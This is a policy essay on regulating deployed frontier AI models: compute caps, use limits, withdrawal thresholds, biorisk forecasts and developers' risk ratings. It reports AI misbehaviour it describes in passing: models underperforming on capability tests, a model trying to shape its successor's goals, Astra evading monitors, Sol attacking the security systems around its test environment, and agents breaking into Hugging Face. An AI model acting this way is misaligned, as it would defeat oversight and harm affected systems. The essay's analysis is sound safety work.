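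Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's public wording was also firmer than its private view. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public risk report put the speed-up of its research below a factor of 2, while the private version said the true figure was plausibly higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

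Efficiency usually triples each year, so two years into a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could match what once took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If AI doubled that pace, two years would bring four years' gains, a factor of 81, and the same run would match 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Epoch's central estimate for GPT-5. This rough calculation is probably too pessimistic, because METR measured test scores at a company that was free to train as much as it liked, and researchers under a cap would have fewer large experiments to learn from. But even half the extra speed would weaken the cap noticeably faster.

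Withdrawal is poorly suited to this problem because a developer can keep using a withdrawn model internally, and the research that Anthropic and METR measured takes place internally. A government would also have to regulate internal use to stop this, and it might then not need to withdraw the model from everyone else.

### Limits on use instead of withdrawal

The most familiar limit is on post-training, which MIRI's draft would restrict to 10^23 FLOP for existing models. That would stop large reinforcement-learning runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and V3 about 3 × 10^24, so making R1 out of V3 probably took several times the limit. But Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training, which would fit under the limit for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The limit also wouldn't restrict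 tools, extra inference or additional copies. Making it too strict would hinder developers from repairing safeguards, which they also do through post-training.

A limit on inference would restrict how many copies run and how long they think. This is practical because compute is, in Anthropic's words, "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But any limit that ordinary customers could live with would still allow a great many copies. For example, a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters needs about 2.4 × 10^12 operations per token, so chips at Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP per second could in theory produce some 40 million tokens a second. That is enough to run about 800,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Even at a tenth of their theoretical speed, the chips could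 run 80,000 copies, the equivalent of a very large research staff.

It may be better to regulate what companies use inference for. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes several tentative proposals. One would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and perhaps 25% on published safety research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable, including the work of AI researchers. Customers could keep using their models, and auditors with extensive access to the company would check the split.

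The group sees a loophole in which a company could have an outside firm generate training data with its model and then buy the data back. To close it, the rule would also have to forbid buying such data or training on customers' records. Another gap is that an outside customer may be an AI developer, whose research would count as permitted external use.

The AI Futures Project's other main idea is to limit the capability of the models that companies use to automate AI research. In the simplest version, a company could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. (Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much milder form, a 14-day wait.) The public would normally get each model before the company used it to develop its successors. The rule would also have the most effect if AI research began to speed itself up quickly, which is when delay would be most useful. Auditors would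 have to decide which AI activity counts as AI research, and the group thinks they could do this with some trial and error.

Under a compute cap, however, the nine-month version would stop working within nine months, because every above-cap model would by then be old enough to do AI research. The strongest of them could do as much of it as its owner liked. A cap would instead need the group's alternative, which bars any model above a fixed level of measured capability from doing AI research. Developers would then have a reason to make their models underperform on the capability tests. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this, for instance by fine-tuning the model on research tasks to see whether its score jumps.

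None of these limits deals with a model that is dangerous in ordinary customers' hands, and they also fall short if the model itself is untrustworthy. The AI Futures Project discusses a company that catches its model trying to shape its successor's goals, and says the company should take that model out of use until good protections exist.

### Do the gains level off?

A defender of grandfathering can reply that these gains would run out. A fixed set of weights has limited capabilities, so once developers have found the best training methods and tools for it, progress should slow until a new base model arrives. If a cap prevents larger base models, the old ones would become somewhat more dangerous for a year or two, with little further increase after that.

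Reinforcement learning becomes more expensive to scale up as it takes a larger share of a company's training budget. When it takes 1% of the budget, the company can increase it tenfold and spend only 9% more in total. Once it takes half the budget, another tenfold increase means spending five and a half times as much. For similar reasons, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. It measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take people. That length has recently been growing about tenfold a year instead of threefold.

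Another post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, raises the possibility that Claude Mythos's unusually large jump in ability came from extra training compute and may therefore be temporary. If so, the biggest gains still depend on larger base models, which a cap prevents.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, by contrast, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Its view on compute deserves more weight than the post about Mythos because METR saw Anthropic's internal figures, while the post's author could find no reliable ones. The Claude Code study also suggests that users were not yet getting everything they could from the models they had.

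Still, all of this evidence comes from a period in which developers kept releasing new models, so it is a poor guide to how much a single model would improve over several years without a successor. The improvement would probably level off somewhat, but no one knows how capable the model would be by then.

The reply is also weaker for AI research than for a model's other dangers. An old model that has stopped improving can still find better algorithms, and developers can use those in new base models below the cap.

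The most direct way to find out whether a model becomes more dangerous after training would be to keep its weights fixed and repeat the same tests every few months with the newest agent software. A treaty could require this for every above-cap model that stays in use. If the scores stopped rising, the regulator could test less often, and if they kept rising, it would have some warning before the model became dangerous enough to withdraw.

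## What "dangerous enough to withdraw" means

A regulator that retests a model every few months still has to decide what result would justify withdrawing it. That depends partly on how it measures danger, because a model can look alarming by one measure and nearly harmless by another. The regulator could measure what the model could do without safeguards, the remaining risk with safeguards in place, or the added risk from having this model available on top of the alternatives.

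### One model measured three ways

Suppose a company offers a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Without safeguards, the model would raise the yearly probability of a catastrophic epidemic by 1 percentage point. Its safeguards stop nine in ten of the people who would otherwise succeed, so the remaining risk is 0.1 points. Several rival models are about as capable and have similar safeguards. If the company withdrew its model, nine in ten of the remaining misusers would succeed with a rival, so the model adds only 0.01 points of risk. In this made-up example, two people could agree on every fact and still differ a hundredfold about the model's danger, depending on whether they account for safeguards and rival models.

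A model's risk without safeguards matters most when nobody can keep the safeguards in place, as with open-weight and stolen models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained their own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, using a web browser and data from experts. The retrained model beat human experts on one set of written questions, which the original model mostly refused to answer, but it did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

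The model could give expert-level answers, but its score on the same written questions was within the margin of error of the scores of three other open-weight models, so it probably added little to what people could already download.

Remaining risk better suits a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company estimates how likely severe harm is with its safeguards in place. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group then assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy.

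But safeguards reduce risk only while they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in Anthropic's filters lasted eleven months, until April 2026. In the made-up example, one month without safeguards would raise the year's risk from 0.1 points to about 0.175 if misusers noticed the gap.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess the risk that open-weight models add compared with existing technology. It found that research was too thin to settle the answer for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The idea of assessing added risk has since become common in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says company safety frameworks are especially valuable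 where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Added risk is also the natural measure for a withdrawal decision, because it is the risk that withdrawal would remove.

### Keeping a model because it has equals

Withdrawing a model may reduce the danger very little if equally capable models remain available. People misusing it can switch to another, and everyone else has the trouble of switching too. The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was partly about this, because weaker models could match the outputs in question.

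*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI, for example, may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but it must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Meta's 2025 framework goes further, because a model reaches its critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two models could each enable the same catastrophe, neither would reach the threshold.

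The argument works only if misusers switch to another model. They would have to know which one could help them, and Williams and colleagues point out that misusers may simply use the most famous model. Switching also has to be easy, and a large open-weight model can be hard to set up. The other model also has to be able to replace the first, but a misuser might want both because each is good at different parts of the job. Where these conditions fail, withdrawing one model removes more risk than the argument implies.

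The availability of substitute models matters much less if the risk is that a model will escape human control by itself, because that doesn't require anyone to misuse it. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and withdrawing one of them cuts that roughly in half.

### How every model can pass while the total risk grows

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* explains that if developers compare each new model with the riskiest one already available, every model can look safe while the increases in risk add up to a level that nobody would have accepted at the start.

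The AI researcher David Krueger makes the complaint more bluntly in a 2026 post, *marginal risk is bs*. He argues that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic is not excused because another laboratory is equally careless. He adds that a developer can stay under any limit on added risk by taking smaller steps, and that if ten developers each add 1% in a month, the total goes up by 10%.

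One commenter replied with a case where the added risk is small. Three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI that could kill everyone. The first to succeed decides everyone's fate, and its AI has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of disaster is 89.3%, compared with 86.4% if there were only two developers, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The arithmetic is right, and Krueger accepted that the original post had treated overlapping risks too simply. But I think the example supports Krueger's side more than it undermines it, because a regulator who looked only at the third developer would miss nearly all of the danger.

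Applying the comparison to the whole group of models solves this problem. A company can decide only about its own models, so it has some reason to take its rivals' models as given. But a government can withdraw several models with one order, and a treaty could cover most of the world's models. Governments, whether acting alone or by treaty, should compare a world with the whole group to a world without it. The second world should include other models only if the order or treaty can't remove them, as with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

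Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers, but uses it to drop an earlier commitment. Previous versions committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The premise is a reason for one company to hesitate before acting alone, but also for a regulator to judge all the companies together. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties governed every relevant developer.

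It also helps to measure danger against a fixed baseline, so that a model doesn't look safer just because equally dangerous ones were released recently. In defining when a model could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

### A break-even calculation

A simple rule combines the risk with what people would lose. Withdraw a model when:

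(yearly probability of catastrophe with the model − probability without it) × loss from the catastrophe > yearly benefit given up

For example, if the catastrophe would kill one million people and each life is valued at $13 million, the loss would be $13 trillion. With a benefit of $100 billion a year, which is 0.77% of that loss, withdrawal is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

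Substitutes affect both the benefits lost and the risk removed by withdrawing a model. If users can move to a nearly equal model, they might lose only $5 billion a year, and the break-even risk falls to about 0.04%. But if misusers move too, and withdrawal removes only a tenth of the model's risk, the model has to be ten times as risky before withdrawal is justified.

| Illustrative situation | Benefit lost per year | Share of the model's risk removed | Yearly risk at which withdrawal breaks even |
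|---|---|---|---|
| No good substitute for anyone | $100 billion | All | 0.8% |
| Good substitute, but misusers don't switch | $5 billion | All | 0.04% |
| Good substitute, and misusers switch | $5 billion | One tenth | 0.4% |
| Good substitute for misusers only | $100 billion | One tenth | 8% |

The last situation could arise because an open-weight model might be good enough for someone making a weapon but a poor replacement for the model that thousands of companies have built into their software.

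The virus-coaching model had a remaining risk of 0.1%. If its misusers would switch to another model, that risk is below the break-even of 0.4% and the model stays available. If they wouldn't, the break-even is 0.04% and the model is withdrawn. The decision depends on how easily misusers change models, which Williams and colleagues could judge only roughly.

Under the same rule, reviewing models as a group can change the decision. Take five nearly equal models that each carry a yearly risk of 0.3%, or roughly 1.5% together. Withdrawing one removes a tenth of its 0.3%, which is worth $3.9 billion a year but costs users $5 billion, so a regulator that reviews them separately keeps all five. Withdrawing all five removes the whole 1.5%, which is worth $195 billion. That exceeds the $100 billion users would lose if nothing comparable were left, so withdrawing the group is worthwhile. The case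 would be weaker if one of the five were an open-weight model, since misusers could still move to it.

The rule is crude because it compares withdrawal only with doing nothing, when tighter safeguards might remove most of the risk at a much lower cost. Its result also depends on the value placed on a life. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that value, the first break-even in the table rises from 0.8% to 1.2%.

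### What forecasters expect from biology

The best-developed forecasts concern epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if large language models (LLMs) reached various abilities.

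The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this before 2030, but the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted protections against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On those figures, these measures would remove most of the extra risk, and a withdrawal would remove only about another 0.1 percentage points.

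Righetti estimates the risk from individuals and very small groups with a six-factor model. The factors include how many people have the relevant training, what share could make a virus, what share would try, and how many people would die if an epidemic took hold. If AI enabled another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make viruses like influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% without further safeguards. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year.

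At $13 million a life, those deaths come to $156 billion, more than the illustrative $100 billion benefit. Eleven reviewers using the same model gave median estimates of 2,000 deaths a year before and 8,000 after. The extra 6,000 deaths come to $78 billion, less than the benefit. The decision therefore depends on whether Righetti's estimates or the reviewers' are used, and both have very wide margins. Righetti's 90% range for the higher probability, for example, runs from 0.15% to 13%.

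Laboratory evidence has since lowered the forecasts a little. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had LLMs, including some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the LLM group and 6.6% of the internet group completed all three core tasks, which was not a statistically significant difference. The median predictions of 77 forecasters had been 27% for the LLM group and 12% for the internet group.

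Among the 65 respondents to a second survey, the median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The second survey defined the event slightly more broadly than the first, because $1 trillion in damage also counted. The initial 0.3% was strikingly low, since o3 had already passed the virology test that was supposed to imply 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants, but the gap is still a reason to be careful about turning a test score into a probability of catastrophe.

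The trial is also out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect. In Parry and colleagues' study, the median forecast would be 0.7% if 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half the LLM group succeeded.

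From a starting point of 0.3%, those results would add 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points. Under the illustrative rule, if the epidemic killed a million people, the added risk would amount to $52 billion a year for the smaller increase, which is below the $100 billion benefit, and $130 billion for the larger, which is above it. If it killed 100,000, the figures would be $5.2 billion and $13 billion, both far below the benefit. These risks come from LLMs in general, so the figures apply to withdrawing the whole group. A single model's share would be smaller, though cyberattacks and loss of control would add to the total.

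### How little a quiet record proves

Defenders of existing models can point out that people have used AI chatbots heavily for about four years without a catastrophe, but at 95% confidence, that record rules out only a yearly probability of catastrophe above about 53%. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of four years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^4, which stays above 5% until p reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%.

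Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, so they learn almost nothing new from the record. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.8% in the same way would take nearly 400 quiet years. For a model released six months ago, the record excludes only yearly probabilities above 99.75%. The earlier years involved less capable models, so they provide little evidence about today's.

A regulator could learn more from how often people get past a model's safeguards, or from how far they get with a dangerous project before someone stops them.

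### Irreversible harm and the burden of proof

A government can reverse a suspension within days, unlike an extinction. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered viruses, but not an AI that permanently took control. They call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry and others guard against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

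The break-even rule values eight billion lives at $13 million each, or about $100 quadrillion in total, so it would justify giving up $100 billion a year to remove a yearly extinction risk of one in a million. No test can measure a risk that small. Applying the rule mechanically would therefore mean withdrawing any model for which someone could tell a halfway plausible story of extinction. The 10% figure also concerns future advances in AI, so it supports stopping the training of stronger models much more directly than withdrawing those already in use.

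The break-even for a suspension is still 0.8%, even though a suspension can be reversed. Suspending a model for three months gives up a quarter of the yearly benefit and avoids roughly a quarter of the yearly risk. A suspension is worth more than that if people use the time to learn or repair something that they couldn't while the model was running. Keeping the model in use also leaves the government free to withdraw it later, unless the catastrophe happens or rivals copy the model's abilities first.

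Withdrawing a model can also cause permanent losses. A patient may die before researchers find a treatment that the model would have helped them find sooner. A security team without its usual model may miss a flaw that lets a thief steal customers' records, and restoring the model a month later won't undo the theft.

The remaining question is who should bear the burden of proof when nobody knows the risk. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range that includes three of the four break-even points in the table. A model will usually stay in use if a government must prove that its risk is above the break-even point, but will usually be withdrawn if the developer must prove that the risk is below it.

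Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that the companies' frameworks, including an earlier version of Anthropic's, fall short of what mature fields expect from a risk assessment. MIRI adds that engineers in those fields don't have to worry about the system actively subverting its own assessment.

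Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, so a rule that puts the whole burden of proof on governments would give companies a reason not to look for dangers. But a rule that puts it all on developers, like a strict version of Miotti and Wasil's standard, would remove safe models for lack of proof. A workable standard would require developers to supply the evidence they can reasonably get, such as trials with novices and attempts by outsiders to break the safeguards. If a developer refused, doubts about its model's safety would count against it. If the evidence was good but inconclusive, the government would have to show why withdrawal was better than tighter safeguards.

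## What AI developers conclude about the models they have deployed

AI developers already have much of the evidence a government would need to decide whether to withdraw a model, and they also judge that evidence themselves. With each frontier model, a developer normally publishes a system card, which describes its tests and safeguards. The card includes a risk determination, the developer's conclusion about how dangerous the model is. Anthropic and OpenAI have both concluded that their newest models are safe enough to offer to the public. OpenAI reached that conclusion about a model that it gives its highest danger rating for cyberattacks.

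### From a test score to a rating

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same procedure. Each sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and then tests the model. If the model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It has separate levels for models that could automate machine-learning research or act stealthily. The current version, 3.1, published in April 2026, added "tracked" levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, staff must write a safety case for a model at a critical level,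 and an internal governance body must approve the case before general release.

Even a simple test score can depend on the developer's judgement, such as how to count refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question multiple-choice test of the unwritten know-how needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI set the threshold at 80%, the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is used. Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.33%), which is below the threshold. But it declined to answer another 16 fully, and OpenAI counts those as successes in case the model knew the answers. That raises the score to 54 (90%), above the threshold. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, since someone with a jailbreak might have got those answers.

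With the same adjustment, Astra passed three of OpenAI's four tests for this level of biological ability. OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be useful. As a precaution, it treats Astra as having reached the level.

Anthropic relies more openly on overall judgement. Its February 2026 policy puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds than the previous version did, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards in detail, describes Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold. If a company doesn't say so in advance, outsiders can't easily tell whether it weighed the results carefully or reached the conclusion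 that suited it.

### The latest ratings

Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

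| Risk | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tested separately from the policy's thresholds | Critical |
| Biological misuse | Below the threshold for novel weapons | High |
| Loss of control | Low | No level; judged through alignment tests and monitoring |
| AI research | Below the threshold | Below High |

The companies' labels don't correspond exactly. In biology, OpenAI's "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Its "Critical" level covers helping experts develop new threats, and is closer to the threshold that Anthropic says its model hasn't reached. Astra scored below the Critical level on all four of OpenAI's current tests of biological design.

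Anthropic's reasons come partly from an exercise with expert teams, described in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. The model seems to save experts a lot of time but not to supply the judgement they would need to develop a new weapon.

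Mowshowitz agrees with that determination but doubts that the method would catch the first model that crosses the threshold, because each new model is only a modest improvement on the last. The weakness of step-by-step comparisons noted earlier also applies within a single company.

The developers' conclusions about AI research are the most open to dispute. OpenAI rates Astra below High, even though the model fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's equivalent finding for Mythos 5.2, which came days after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. An error in these conclusions would matter more for a compute cap than for withdrawal, because the research happens inside the company.

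### Why Anthropic rates loss of control as low

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the company's rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that a severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

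Anthropic offers four arguments against unnoticed misalignment in its current models. One draws on experience with earlier models, and another on experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to go wrong. The other two draw on how Anthropic trained the current models and on its tests of their alignment. Anthropic thinks each argument alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they show it is "very unlikely".

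Combining the arguments is reasonable if they are independent. For example, if the odds that a model has this kind of misalignment start out even and each argument cuts them to a third, four independent arguments bring the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four shared one flaw and so counted as a single argument, the probability would be 25%. A partly shared flaw is quite conceivable, since Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine several of the arguments at once.

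In the same report, Anthropic considers a catastrophe from the misalignment it knows about, or from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, less likely to arise from customers' use than from use inside the company. If that is right, withdrawing the model from customers would leave most of this risk in place.

OpenAI tested for loss of control but gives no level for it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with the tempting shortcut of attacking the surrounding security systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests and that Astra never did.

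OpenAI warns that a model that doesn't fail in tests may still be unreliable elsewhere. It also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to. This makes the good results somewhat less reassuring, because monitoring is the backup if alignment training fails.

### What "Critical" means, and why OpenAI released Astra anyway

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

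The most direct evidence comes from supervised tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser's source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, but contributed no ideas of their own. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, though the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

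Other results are less clear. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited one it recalled from a later year. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. To succeed, Astra may have needed the time and extra agents it had in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI also rates the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute support both ratings.

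OpenAI rates a model on what it can do, but decides whether to release it based on the risk that remains after safeguards. It can therefore release a Critical model, but requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened these protections. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow. Other customers get a model that refuses more requests, and automatic systems monitor for misuse and for unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI admits that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including security work.

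In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. That is a big improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time with Astra (1 − 0.915^10) and more than 99% of the time with Sol. Real attempts are not fully independent, and the tests use requests written to defeat a model. Still, the case for releasing Astra depends heavily on other safeguards, such as classifiers that screen conversations and stricter limits on suspicious accounts.

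OpenAI concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It doesn't give a probability, so nobody can compare the result with a break-even point. US senator Chris Van Hollen has called for the release to be reconsidered. A useful review would concentrate on how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI already concedes that the model is dangerous without them.

### When a rating changes after release

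A company may also find out after release that a model is more dangerous than it thought. The main checks in these frameworks come too early to deal with that. Google DeepMind's safety case is due before general release, and OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the company would withdraw a deployed model and offer a less capable one in its place if the model turned out to need safeguards that Anthropic could not yet provide and temporary measures were not enough. The policy of February 2026 gives fixed thresholds a smaller role, which probably makes automatic withdrawal less likely. But it also introduced regular risk reports covering all of Anthropic's models, so the company now has a regular occasion to reassess those it has already released.

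Anthropic has raised its risk rating for a deployed model at least once. In June 2026 it rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low". (The system card's summary first said "low" by mistake, and the company corrected it.) In its August report, which covers Mythos 5, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". It explained in the September system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, that it had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It released Mythos 5.1 with the new rating.

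This was a sensible reason to change the rating, and "low" may still be low enough to keep offering the model. But Anthropic did not publish a level at which it would withdraw the model, so customers and governments could not tell how close the change had brought the model to withdrawal.

OpenAI has acted more firmly on models used only by its own staff. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. After it realised that Astra might be Critical, it also suspended any internal work with the model that did not meet its new safety rules, until staff made that work comply.

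OpenAI treated its public products differently because it believes, based on later testing, that their safeguards would have prevented the break-in. That is a fair reason for the distinction, provided the safeguards are switched on.

### Models that the companies held back

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The concerns were whether the model stayed within what its user had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Two days later Google temporarily withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and restricted who could use it (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

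Anthropic went further in November, when its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it would pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage about the delay to LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter there pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

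The AI Futures Project thinks this isn't enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei considers a full stop to AI development both infeasible and undesirable. They mainly disagree about future models, and Anthropic's measures also leave existing models in service.

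So the companies will withhold a new model over problems that have not led them to withdraw an old one. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli thinks withholding such a model should hardly need debate. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Baronchelli compares GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no one would expect a carmaker to sell. But carmakers also recall cars they have already sold, so the comparison equally supports withdrawing a deployed model.

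There are good reasons to tolerate somewhat more risk in a released model than in an unreleased one, because customers have built the released model into their work. The break-even rule gives a rough idea of how much more. Suppose a new model would be worth $5 billion a year more to its users than the model they already have. Holding it back for a year costs them $5 billion. Withdrawing it a year after release costs them the same amount, plus perhaps another $5 billion to switch back. With these invented figures and a catastrophe valued at $13 trillion, the break-even risk is about 0.04% for the unreleased model and about 0.08% for the released one, so a company should tolerate about twice as much risk in a model already in use. The difference would shrink in later years because users pay the switching cost only once.

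A less capable model can also be acceptable with weaker safeguards. Sol did much worse than Astra on refusals and on the shortcut test, but it was much less able to do damage. It would be a mistake to withdraw Sol merely because it couldn't meet the standard OpenAI set for a more dangerous model.

The rest of the difference is harder to defend. Someone has to approve a model before it is released, so doubt about its safety keeps it in the laboratory. Once it is out, it stays available unless someone intervenes, so the same doubt leaves it in use, even though the model itself has not changed. Withdrawing it would also cost the company revenue and mean admitting that the original decision was wrong, while holding back an unreleased model can earn the company some praise.

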